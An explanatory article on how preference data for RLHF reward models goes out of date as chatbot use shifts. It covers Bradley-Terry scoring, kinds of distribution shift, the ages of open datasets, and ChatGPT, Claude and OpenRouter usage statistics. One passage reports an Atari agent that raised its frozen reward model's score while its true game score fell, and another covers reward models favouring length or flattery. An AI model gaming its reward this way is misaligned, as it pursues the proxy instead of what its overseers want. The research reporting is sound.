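# How chatbot use changes over time and how preference data goes out of date

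## What preference data is and why it can go out of date

Preference data records which of two answers to the same request someone judged better. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use it to train the underlying language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, and developers can train a model on enough of these choices even though nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer.

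Preference data records choices that people made in a particular year, about requests that were typical then and answers that the models of that year could write. Whether the data still serves its purpose later depends on how developers use it in training.

### From a choice between two answers to a trained chatbot

A preference pair consists of a prompt (the user's request and any conversation before it), two answers, and a record of which answer the judge preferred. A preference dataset is a collection of these pairs, and a snapshot is a dataset that nobody adds to any more.

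*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, collected its preference pairs. Paid crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help with any task that could be done in text. At each turn they saw two answers and picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation yielded about four comparisons. In a separate task, the workers tried to provoke harmful behavior and picked the more harmful answer, which then counted as the worse of the two. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, and at one stage about 20 prolific workers supplied about 80% of the data. When Anthropic's researchers judged a sample of pairs themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. So even new preference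 data is noisy, and it reflects the taste of the people who judged it.

Training a chatbot takes far more judgments than people can supply. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and one answer and gives back a single number, the score. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

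Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.0 and the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2.0 gives 88%. Only the difference counts, so scores of 7.0 and 6.0 also give 73%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer). If the model gave the preferred answer a 73% chance of winning, the penalty is 0.31. Had the person chosen the other answer, the penalty would have been 1.31 and the correction larger. The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, and random guessing would achieve 50%.

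The model that actually writes the answers goes by the name of policy. During its training it receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, give the standard objective, which in words is:

maximize (average score) − β × (distance of the policy from where it started)

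The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities for each answer have moved, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind of text for which the scores are meaningful.

Old prompts can enter this process twice. Bai and colleagues trained the policy on 137,000 prompts from the preference dataset itself and another 369,000 that a language model generated after being shown about ten existing human queries at a time as examples. The dataset's mix of requests, called its prompt distribution, thus shaped both the reward model and the policy's training. Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimization, but this doesn't make the pairs any more recent.

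### Three changes that can follow collection

A developer might have collected preference pairs in 2022 for the prompt "My Python script crashes, can you fix it?", with the script pasted underneath.

**Covariate shift** means that the prompts change while the preferred answer to any given prompt stays the same. For example, requests to repair code might have grown from 2% of prompts in 2022 to 20% today. Users who paste in a broken script still want the same kind of answer, but a dataset collected in 2022 contains few of these requests.

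**Response shift** is the change in the answers being compared when a newer policy writes them. In 2022, one answer might have fixed the crash and the other not. Today both fix it, and the judge has to look for smaller differences, such as whether an answer also caught a second bug further down. Bai and colleagues found that judging gets harder as the answers improve. One of their reward models was 74% accurate on answers from their earliest model, 70% on answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several (usually 16), and 67% on answers from policies trained by reinforcement learning. Its training data included all three kinds, so the decline reflects answers being closer in quality more than it reflects stale data.

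**A change in standards** means that people now prefer a different answer to the same prompt. Users in 2022 might have liked a paragraph of explanation with a corrected script, while users who now fix thirty scripts a day might want only the code. The old records are then wrong about current preferences, and adding more pairs from the same period would only train the reward model to favor the wrong answer more strongly.

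The three can be written as parts of one product. The probability of finding a given record in the data is

p(prompt) × p(two answers, given the prompt) × p(choice, given the prompt and the answers)

and covariate shift alters the first factor, response shift the middle one, and a change in standards the last. Statisticians often draw the line elsewhere. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021), a work on medical prediction, defines covariate shift as any change in a model's inputs that leaves the link from inputs to outcomes alone. A reward model's inputs include the answers, so on that definition response shift is a covariate shift too. It is still worth keeping them apart, because the remedies differ. A developer can deal with response shift by having the current policy answer the old prompts again and collecting new judgments. Covariate shift calls for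 new prompts.

This worry predates today's chatbots. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) named distributional shift as one of the main obstacles to training from human feedback. They considered it more severe for the reward model than for the policy, because further training can sometimes fix a policy that fails in new conditions if the reward model is still intact. They also reproduced an experiment with Atari video games in which researchers froze a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The score from the reward model kept rising while the agent's true game score fell sharply. Training had produced behavior that the reward model could not score accurately, even though no user had changed.

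### Why new prompts harm a real reward model

If a reward model's scores gave the right probability that people would prefer one answer to another, for every prompt and every pair of answers, a change in the mix of prompts would not harm it, because there would be no prompts that it scored badly. Its accuracy might still rise or fall a little, since people agree more on some questions than on others, but no other model would do better.

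Suppose a reward model is right on 80% of pairs about everyday questions and 60% of pairs about code. If a tenth of the prompts are about code and the rest are everyday questions, its overall accuracy is 78%. If code grows to six tenths, its accuracy falls to 68%, even though neither the model nor people's preferences have changed.

In statistical theory, a model is "well specified" if some setting of its parameters reproduces the truth exactly. Ordinary training on old data then also leads to the best model for new inputs, as *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) recounts. If no setting reproduces the truth, training produces a compromise that suits the old mix of inputs, which can be far from the best one for the new mix.

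*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves a strong form of the optimistic result, that for a large set of well-specified problems, training on old data alone finds the best predictor for the new data. The error is roughly proportional to Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n, where n is the number of old examples, and I_S and I_T measure how much the old and new inputs reveal about each of the model's parameters. The error is larger when the new prompts depend on parameters about which the old prompts revealed little, so the guarantee depends on having enough data. For example, a dataset with very few code prompts would have to be much bigger to produce a reward model that works well on code.

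Real reward models fall short on both counts, partly because a single score per answer cannot express every pattern of preference. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three equally common types of people. Together, they prefer the second answer to the first, the first to the third, and the third to the second, each time by two to one. No set of three scores can reproduce this cycle. If the old policy wrote mostly the first two answers, training would put the second above the first; if it wrote all three equally often, training would give them the same score. The fitted reward model therefore depends on which policy supplied the answers. How often real preferences form such cycles is a long-unsettled question, so it is hard to say how much this matters in practice.

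The more ordinary problem is a shortage of data. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) points out that limited preference data cannot separate the true reward from wrong alternatives that fit the same pairs. If the better answer was also the longer one in most of the training pairs, then "more correct is better" and "longer is better" both explain much of the evidence. Ye and colleagues call a feature a "shortcut" if it correlates with people's choices in the training data without causing them, such as length, an agreeable tone or flattery.

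A reward model that learns a shortcut, such as favoring longer answers, can fail when only the prompts change. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preferred answer is the longer one in 59% of pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data, but in 43% of pairs in Anthropic's data on harmful requests and 34% in RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. A reward model that only favored longer answers would therefore do better than chance on requests for help and worse than chance on harmful requests, presumably because a short refusal is often the better reply to a harmful request.

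Trained reward models rely heavily on such cues. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests reward models on pairs of a better and a worse answer, presenting each answer in several styles, from plain text to longer text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The better answer has the more elaborate style in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the worse answer has the more elaborate style in Hard pairs. In *DynaCF* (2026), Liu, Miao and colleagues trained a reward model in the standard way on HelpSteer3, an open dataset from Nvidia, starting from the small language model Qwen3-4B. It scored 91.3% on the Easy pairs, 74.4% on the Normal pairs and 41.3% on the Hard pairs, which is worse than guessing. They then gave less weight in training to pairs on which the model's scores shifted when only the surface style changed, which raised the Hard score to 50.0%, the same as guessing.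 RM-Bench is designed to expose reliance on style, so the standard model's 50-point gap between Easy and Hard pairs does not estimate how much accuracy a reward model would lose if live traffic changed. Only a test on later conversations can measure that loss.

### Old snapshots are still in use

In a study published in May 2026, Le and colleagues trained reward models on datasets that included Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, from 2022, and UltraFeedback, from 2023. Companies with live products can collect their own preference pairs, but outside researchers depend largely on open datasets like these. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives release dates for the common ones, and *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists the sources of its 63,967 prompts.

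| Dataset | Released | Source and age of the prompts | Who judged the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless (HH-RLHF) | April 2022 | Crowdworkers' own messages, early 2022 or before | Crowdworkers |
| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | Six existing public datasets, 2023 or before | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | October 2024 | ShareGPT (conversations that ChatGPT users volunteered), up to April 2023 | Human annotators |
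| Skywork-Preference | October 2024 | A combination of existing datasets, HelpSteer2 among them | Humans and language models |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | March 2025 | ShareGPT, up to April 2023, for code and languages other than English; WildChat (a larger set of chatbot conversations), up to April 2024, for the rest | Human specialists and general annotators |

A preference dataset's release date is a poor guide to its age. HelpSteer3-Preference came out in March 2025 with answers from 17 models that were popular in August 2024, but its code prompts date from April 2023 at the latest. By December 2026 those prompts were more than three and a half years old. Wang and colleagues, who created the dataset, suspect that its non-English ShareGPT prompts are fairly easy, because ChatGPT was weaker then and its users may have asked less of it. Newer datasets can also reuse old prompts. Skywork-Preference,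 for example, includes data from HelpSteer2. Anyone judging whether a dataset is current therefore needs separate dates for the prompts, the answers and the judgments. In UltraFeedback, all three date from 2023 or earlier. Its answers come from models as weak as Alpaca-7B, and its judge was the 2023 version of GPT-4.

A model trained on one snapshot of preferences can be less accurate on another. When Le and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3's original labels, it reached 79% accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs but 61% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. The same model reached 73% on Anthropic's pairs when trained on Anthropic's own data. HelpSteer3's prompts are more than three times as long on average (565 tokens, or word pieces, against 162), and the two datasets also used different models to write the answers and different rules for judging them. Le and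 colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot show which of these differences caused the gap in accuracy, because they all occur together.

The owners of a preference dataset may not plan to update it. Anthropic's public repository of preference pairs also holds a related set of transcripts in which people try to provoke harmful answers. The datasheet in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) states that Anthropic hosts these transcripts but does not maintain them and will not update them.

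## How consumer chatbot use has changed since 2024

Most prompts in the open preference datasets date from early 2024 or before, and consumers have since changed what they ask chatbots for. The largest public record of this change is OpenAI's monthly statistics on ChatGPT requests, which are free for outside researchers to use (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, 2026). The statistics run from July 2024 to September 2026 and cover the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, which individuals generally manage for themselves (OpenAI, *Signals individual data*, 2026).

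### Writing and coding help lost share

OpenAI samples a million messages from each month, and a language model gives each one of 23 labels, such as translation or how-to advice. OpenAI then groups the labels into seven topics. The shares below come from *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), which is based on all 24 spreadsheets in the release. The topic descriptions follow OpenAI's guide to the data.

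| Topic | What it includes | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Editing the user's text, personal messages, translation, summaries and arguments, fiction | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | How-to advice, tutoring, ideas, health and fitness | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical help | Programming, calculation, data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Multimedia | Making or interpreting images, other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
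| Seeking information, self-expression and other, combined | Facts, products and recipes; small talk, personal reflection and role play; unclear requests | 24.3% | 37.1% |

The last row is the share of messages outside the four topics above it. It includes information-seeking, which *ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) puts at about a fifth of all messages, roughly level with writing. The rest of the row, about a sixth of all messages, is self-expression and unclassified requests. Practical guidance has been the largest topic in every month since March 2025, mainly because writing fell. Its own share rose only two points over the whole period.

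Coding help's share of messages fell in these figures, although programming is commonly said to be taking over AI use. The figures count coding under technical help, along with calculation and data analysis, so it made up at most 4.6% of messages in September 2026. Its share could have avoided falling only if coding was barely a third of technical help in July 2024 and nearly all of it two years later. Americans' work requests moved in a similar direction. *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% of these requests in a year, while computer tasks fell to 6.7%. Some coding has presumably moved to agents such as OpenAI's Codex, which Signals leaves out. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026.

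People probably ask ChatGPT for technical help more often than they did in 2024, even though its share of messages fell from 13.5% to 4.6% as other requests grew much faster. TechSpot reports that ChatGPT's daily messages rose from about 451 million in June 2024 to over 2.6 billion in June 2025. Applying the earlier and later shares to these totals gives about 61 million and 120 million technical help messages a day, though the dates don't match exactly. Developers therefore still need preference pairs about code, but these should make up a smaller part of a dataset meant to match this traffic.

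If a developer had drawn prompts at random from ChatGPT's messages in July 2024 and never added to them, the dataset would have been out of date by September 2026. Its share of technical help requests would have been almost three times the share in actual use, and its share of requests involving images and other media would have been less than a quarter of the actual share. The shortage of images is worse in some countries. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that multimedia made up more than one in ten messages in countries such as Brazil and Colombia in the second quarter of 2026. Many preference datasets contain only text, and reweighting text prompts cannot train a reward model to predict which of two pictures people prefer.

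Requests related to work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of messages over the same period. A separate classifier labels each request as work or non-work, based on the user's last message and the conversation before it. Its instructions give "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. The share differs widely between subscription plans. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in September 2026 about three quarters of requests on the Free plan had nothing to do with work, compared with 57.6% on Go, a cheap paid plan. A company whose customers mostly pay for their chatbot could therefore have a very different mix of requests from the average in the table.

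### Whom the figures leave out

Signals excludes business accounts, Codex, users under 18, people who have deleted their accounts and people who do not allow OpenAI to train on their conversations. OpenAI warns that the figures probably understate business and technical use.

The fall in work-related requests is hard to interpret because the sample excludes business accounts. An accountant might have used a personal ChatGPT account for office work in 2024, then switched to a business account when their employer bought one. Their work questions would no longer enter the sample, even if they asked as many as before, while their questions about recipes still would. If enough people switched, the work-related share would fall even if nobody's habits had changed. The figures show that the use of consumer accounts has become more personal, but not whether people use ChatGPT less for work overall.

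OpenAI cannot use conversations from people who opt out of training as training prompts, so a sample without them resembles the material available for a new preference dataset. But the chatbot still has to answer these users, who probably ask about more sensitive matters than other people do. Neither Signals nor a dataset built from permitted conversations would show whether they do.

Chance barely affects the worldwide shares. With a million messages a month, random sampling would move a share of around 20% by less than a tenth of a percentage point. OpenAI also adds noise to the counts (differential privacy) so that readers can learn almost nothing about any single message from the published figures. Under the formula in OpenAI's guide to the first release, which used 100,000 messages a month, the noise typically changes a count by tens of messages or fewer. Noise matters more for small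 groups, such as one topic in one US state, and OpenAI withholds figures based on 100 or fewer messages.

Mistakes by the classifier are a larger worry, because a bigger sample does not remove them. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology*, which describes the release that ran to December 2025, reports that the classifier received up to ten earlier messages for context and at most the first 5,000 characters of any message, so it could miss a request typed below a long pasted report. OpenAI compared the classifier's labels with human labels on public conversations from WildChat, a collection from a third-party chatbot, because its researchers do not read ChatGPT users' messages. If the classifier makes the same mistakes at the same rate every month, the measured level of a topic will be wrong but its trend will be about right. The trend is less reliable if the kinds of messages the classifier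 mislabels become more common.

The choice of categories can matter more than errors in applying them. Researchers at Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* project asked a panel of 73,852 people in the United States to share their ChatGPT conversations from July 2025 to June 2026. When a language model named one main subject for each conversation, 10.2% were about health and medicine. When a classifier checked every conversation for health content and counted emotional support as part of it, the share was 22%. A developer who compares an old preference dataset with current traffic has to label both with the same categories and instructions, or the comparison will partly measure the change in labels.

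### Why an earlier study found a larger rise in information-seeking

OpenAI's economists and academic colleagues published the first large study of this kind, *How People Use ChatGPT*, in September 2025. It classified messages using the same written instructions as Signals. According to United Nations University's summary of the results, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, information-seeking rose from 14% to 24% and writing fell from 36% to 24%. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study* reports that the rise in information-seeking took a single year. Southern notes that information-seeking rose less in the October 2026 release than in the earlier data, even though the newer series covers more than two years.

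OpenAI's methodology page describes a sampling difference that could explain much of the gap, though it does not specify which topics the difference affects. For the 2025 paper, the researchers sampled conversations and then picked one message at random from each. For Signals, they sample messages directly, so a conversation with twenty messages counts twenty times as much as a conversation with one. In the 2025 paper, the two count equally.

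Suppose that people who look up a fact send two messages per conversation and everyone else sends five. If lookups grow from 15% to 30% of conversations, the 2025 paper's method would give a rise of 15 points. As a share of messages, lookups would grow from about 7% to about 15%, a rise of 8 points. The assumption that lookups are shorter is a guess, but a natural one, since a person who wants to know when a shop closes has little reason to continue after the answer.

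Counting by message is usually better for preference data, because a long conversation contains more answers for the reward model to score. Anthropic's 2022 data also gives long conversations more weight, because it includes a comparison at every turn. Counting by conversation makes more sense if a developer plans to take only one prompt from each.

The newer release also implies that something besides information-seeking grew. The last row of the table gained 12.8 points, so if information-seeking gained less than the 10 points reported in the 2025 paper, self-expression and unclassified requests together gained more than 2.8 points. This fits Rijo's summary that people now use ChatGPT more for chatting as well as for looking things up. Small talk and personal reflection are hard to score with a reward model trained mostly on tasks, because there is often no correct answer and people may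 disagree about how warm or frank a reply should be.

Figures from the 2025 paper and Signals can't be reliably joined into one series. In the paper, the share of requests unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% in June 2025. In Signals, it rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026. Using the paper's figures up to mid-2025 and Signals after that would wrongly suggest that personal use had recently declined, when it rose substantially in both. OpenAI also restated earlier months when it raised the monthly sample from 300,000 to a million, so figures from different releases of Signals don't match exactly either.

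### New users and changed habits

A topic can grow because existing users change what they ask for, or because new users ask for different things. Both happen with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many distinct tasks. But total messages grew almost sixfold in the year to June 2025, far more than a 50% increase per person could produce. TechSpot attributes much of the recent growth to new sign-ups.

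New users have changed the demographic mix of people who use chatbots. In Rijo's analysis, users with typically feminine first names sent 51.8% of messages in September 2026, up from 42.2% in July 2024. The share for adults under 25 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share for people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%.

These shifts are too small to explain the changes in topic by themselves. If technical help made up 20% of messages from users with masculine names and 6% of messages from users with feminine names, and neither group changed its habits, the change in the balance between the groups would lower the overall share of technical help by 1.3 points. It actually fell by 8.9 points. Rijo also found the same changes in most of the roughly 150 countries in the data, so ChatGPT's spread to new places does not fully explain them.

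That still doesn't settle the matter, since a man who joined in 2026 may want quite different things from a man who joined in 2023. To separate newcomers from changed habits, a researcher has to follow the same people over time. If nobody has left, the change in a topic's share splits into two parts:

change in share = (existing users' share now − existing users' share before) + n × (newcomers' share now − existing users' share now)

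Suppose writing has fallen from 34% of messages to 22%, and newcomers send 80% of current messages. Writing might still make up 30% of existing users' messages but only 20% of newcomers'. Changed habits would then account for 4 points of the fall and newcomers for 8. Or writing might make up 22% of both groups' messages, in which case changed habits account for all 12 points. Monthly totals such as those in Signals would be the same in both cases.

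Researchers at Microsoft followed about 12,000 users of Bing Copilot, the chatbot attached to Microsoft's search engine, in 2024. Simple lookup fell from 62.4% of use to 49.2%, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. New users accounted for more of these changes than shifts in existing users' habits did.

Lookup lost share to text generation on Bing Copilot, while on ChatGPT writing lost share and information-seeking gained. One plausible reason is that people first came to Bing Copilot to search and to ChatGPT to write, and later users discovered or already knew that each product could do both. A developer can't assume that a trend on one chatbot applies to another. The Microsoft result also comes from one search product in one year, so it doesn't establish that newcomers have played an equally large part in changes at ChatGPT since then.

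If newcomers do cause most of the change, a fixed panel of users will mostly miss it. A developer who recruited a panel in 2024 and asked its members every few months which answers they preferred might see little change, even if the requests reaching the chatbot had changed considerably. Newcomers may also judge answers differently. A programmer who has used chatbots for three years may want a terse reply, while a retired person in their first week may want each step explained. The arrival of many newcomers would be a covariate shift, but it could also look like a change in standards even though no individual had changed their mind.

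Researchers outside the large companies can rarely follow users of a commercial chatbot, so many rely on WildChat instead. The Microsoft researchers, who also studied WildChat, warned that it overrepresents power users and that 39% of its conversations come from templates, blocks of text that someone reuses with a few details changed. If a few people run the same template hundreds of times, a topic can seem popular and then seem to collapse when they stop. These problems matter for HelpSteer3-Preference, which includes prompts from WildChat. Removing near-identical prompts would reduce the influence of templates, but it would not correct the shortage of occasional users.

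### Weekly, seasonal and event-driven changes

Some differences between an old dataset and current traffic will reverse on their own. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that personal use made up about 35% of Claude's traffic on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. That gap of nearly 15 points recurs every week, while the share of ChatGPT requests unrelated to work took more than two years to rise 19.4 points. The two companies measure different products with different classifiers, but a team that compared a Tuesday in 2024 with a Saturday in 2026 could easily see a lasting trend where much of the change came from the day of the week.

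Monthly totals remove most of this weekend effect. If traffic were equal every day, the share of personal messages would be only about one percentage point higher in a 30-day month with ten weekend days than in one with eight. OpenAI also weights its sample so that each day counts in proportion to the number of messages people sent that day.

Chatbot topics also vary by time of day. In the Rutgers panel, work questions peaked mid-morning at about one in nine conversations, and health questions peaked around 5 and 6 a.m. at about one in eight. A developer who gathered prompts only during California office hours would collect too few of the questions Californians ask before dawn, although users in other time zones would fill some of the gap.

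Yearly cycles are harder to average out because few teams collect prompts evenly over twelve months. In the Rutgers panel, questions about schoolwork rose in late August, dipped at Thanksgiving, halved over the winter break and fell again in summer. Anthropic found that requests about taxes were eight times as common as usual at the US filing deadline. If taxes normally made up 0.5% of requests, they would briefly reach 4% in April. A preference dataset collected that week would contain far too many tax questions for the rest of the year, while one collected in October might contain too few to teach a reward model to recognize a good answer about deductions.

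Other peaks have no fixed date. Sports questions in the panel followed the big games, and political questions followed the news. A dataset with thousands of pairs about politics could still lack any about a law passed last week, and a reward model trained on it would have to score answers about that law using what it had learned from other topics. About 7.8% of the panel's conversations involved politics, government or law, and in 53% of these the person was asking about their own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Those questions depend more on deadlines and rule changes than on the day's headlines, so the category combines requests that rise and fall for different reasons.

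The Rutgers researchers can match schoolwork to term dates, so a seasonal explanation is convincing. But for most subjects, twelve months of data are not enough to tell a seasonal change from a trend. If questions about gardening doubled between January and June, the cause could be spring, or more gardeners could have started using chatbots. A second year of data would help, because a seasonal rise would reverse and then return at about the same time.

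The Signals series also starts and ends at different points in the school year. Most schools in the northern hemisphere are on holiday in July and back in session by September. Practical guidance includes tutoring, so some or all of its two-point gain might come from pupils returning to class. Homework also includes essays and calculations, which would raise writing and technical help in September, so the lasting declines in those topics could be somewhat larger than the table shows. OpenAI's monthly spreadsheets allow a comparison of September 2024 with September 2026, which would remove most of the school calendar's effect.

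## The move to coding agents and delegated tasks

OpenAI's consumer statistics don't include Codex, the company's product for handing whole tasks to an AI agent. An agent is a language model that works in many steps. It calls a tool, such as a program that runs code or opens a file, reads the result and chooses the next step, often without another message from the user. Agents barely appeared in usage data at the start of 2025. By September 2026 they accounted for most of the text processed on at least one large service.

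### Agentic use on OpenRouter

OpenRouter passes its customers' requests to hundreds of models from different companies and records how much text each request uses. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes about two quadrillion tokens of this traffic, roughly 2% of the world's total. It counts tokens as agentic if the model's response ends in a tool call, which is a request for an action such as running a program or querying a database.

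| Month | All tokens (trillions) | Agentic tokens (trillions) | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 3.5 | 0.04 | 1.0% |
| September 2025 | 21.4 | 1.8 | 8.5% |
| December 2025 | 26.0 | 5.6 | 21.5% |
| April 2026 | 91.2 | 49.2 | 53.9% |
| September 2026 (first 27 days) | 483.3 | 371.1 | 76.8% |

The agentic share rose unevenly at first. It jumped to 15.4% in May 2025, fell to 8.5% in June and stayed near that level until September. A few heavy customers starting and stopping could produce a jump like that, but the later growth is much harder to explain this way. Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a new version of its coding agent, on September 29, 2025, and the share then rose every month for a year. Non-agentic use also grew, from 19.6 trillion tokens in September 2025 to 112.2 trillion in September 2026, so developers still need preference pairs for ordinary requests.

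Counting tool calls separates agents from chatbots only roughly. An agent's closing message to the user counts as non-agentic because it ends in ordinary text. A chatbot that looks up the weather before answering produces one agentic response. Johnston and colleagues found that, during a week in June 2026, 21.9% of ChatGPT turns and only 60.3% of Codex turns used at least one external tool.

OpenRouter's data also probably overrepresent developers and sophisticated users, as Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) warn in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. The average account uses more than five different models, and someone who just wants a recipe has little reason to use OpenRouter. People who use Claude Code or Codex through a subscription are mostly missing because they connect to Anthropic or OpenAI directly. The 76.8% is therefore a poor estimate of the agentic share of all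 AI use, although other companies' data confirm the direction of the change.

### From tokens to requests

Token shares exaggerate how often people use agents. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenRouter's counts include both the text sent to a model and the text it writes. At each step, an agent usually sends the model the whole session so far, including files it has opened and the results of earlier actions. Suppose a session starts with 5,000 tokens and each of ten steps adds 2,000. The finished transcript is 25,000 tokens long, but the model has processed 140,000 tokens of input because the agent sent most of the text several times.

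The labor-market study by Borri and colleagues contains what is needed to convert tokens to requests. OpenRouter labeled the type of task in about 0.1% of its requests from June 14 to October 11, 2026. Dividing a type's share of tokens by its average tokens per request gives a number proportional to how many requests there were:

share of requests = (token share ÷ tokens per request) ÷ (sum of this ratio over all types)

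| Type of task | Share of tokens | Tokens per request | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks, such as carrying out a workflow or planning its steps | 33.3% | 48,282 | 13.7% |
| Coding | 33.2% | 61,007 | 10.8% |
| Extracting and converting data | 6.4% | 6,783 | 18.8% |
| Everything else | 27.1% | 9,477 | 56.7% |

For agent tasks the ratio is 33.3 ÷ 48,282, or about 0.00069. The four ratios add up to about 0.00504, so agent tasks make up 13.7% of requests. Agent and coding tasks together account for 66.5% of tokens but only 24.5% of requests. The 66.5% does not belong in the same series as the 76.8%, because the task labels describe the kind of work, while the monthly figures depend on whether a response ends in a tool call.

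Request counts can also overstate how many instructions people give, because an agent can send dozens of requests after a person types a single sentence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each user prompt led to about ten actions on average. If every eleven agent and coding requests on OpenRouter came from one human prompt, and each request of any other kind came from its own prompt, agent and coding work would make up only 3% of human prompts.

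That figure is probably too low. Some coding requests are single questions about code, with no agent involved. Many of the other requests also come from software. The largest category, classification and tagging, makes up 26.5% of all requests, and much of it presumably comes from programs sending text to be sorted automatically. Leaving out that category and the data tasks would raise the estimate to about 7%, still far below two thirds.

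The amount of agentic work in a preference dataset could therefore vary widely depending on whether the dataset is matched to traffic by tokens, requests or human prompts. The right unit depends on what the reward model has to score. If it gives one score to each finished task, a developer should count tasks, and the number of human prompts is the closer approximation. If it scores every step an agent takes, requests are a better guide. Token shares are mainly useful for estimating computing costs.

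### Coding moved between products

Anthropic offers Claude through a chat website, Claude.ai, and through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. Claude Code accounts for a large share of API traffic. Anthropic (2026) compared a week of use in February 2026 with a sample from November 2025, assigning each conversation to a task from O*NET, a US database of what workers in each occupation do. The ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of conversations on Claude.ai, partly because coding was moving to the API and Claude Code. Since August 2025, the share of computer and mathematical tasks had fallen by 18% on Claude.ai and risen by 14% on the API.

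The five-point drop does not measure how much coding moved, because other uses of Claude.ai also changed over the same three months. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, partly because students in some countries were on winter break, and personal use rose from 35% to 42% as more casual users signed up. Both changes would have altered the ten most common tasks even if every programmer had stayed on the website. Coding also remained common on the website, where computer and mathematical tasks still made up 35% of conversations, more than any other group.

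Coding can also become harder to recognize once it moves to agents. Claude Code splits a job into many small requests, and Anthropic's classifier labels each one as a separate task. A programmer's request to repair a website might be recorded as separate entries for reading files, changing a database and running tests. Coding on the API grew from November to February, but the top ten tasks' share of API traffic stayed about level because the work was spread over many labels. A team looking for one fast-growing coding category could miss much of the growth.

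Claude Cowork is an agent for office work. The Decoder reports that business operations and text-based work made up about half of 1.2 million Cowork sessions in May 2026. Software development made up a small part because developers tend to use Claude Code. Prompts from Cowork would therefore be a poor substitute for prompts from Claude Code, even though both are agents from the same company.

Some groups at OpenAI have gone much further than others in moving to agents. Johnston and colleagues compared Codex and ChatGPT use over the four weeks ending June 11, 2026.

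| | Individual accounts | Organizational accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |

Output tokens include only the text the model writes, so rereading the same files does not inflate these shares. The shares are high because people who use Codex use it heavily. On individual accounts, the average Codex user generated at least about 20 times as much text there as the average ChatGPT user did in ChatGPT. Agents therefore make up a sixth of all use on these accounts when measured by tokens, even though only a small share of users use them.

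OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, know the models well and received training in using Codex for their work, so their experience is mainly useful for showing how fast usage can change under these unusual conditions. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output rose from close to zero in January 2026 to about 20% in early April, and then to about 75% within a month. A preference collection project planned in March around those departments' traffic could have been out of date before it delivered any data.

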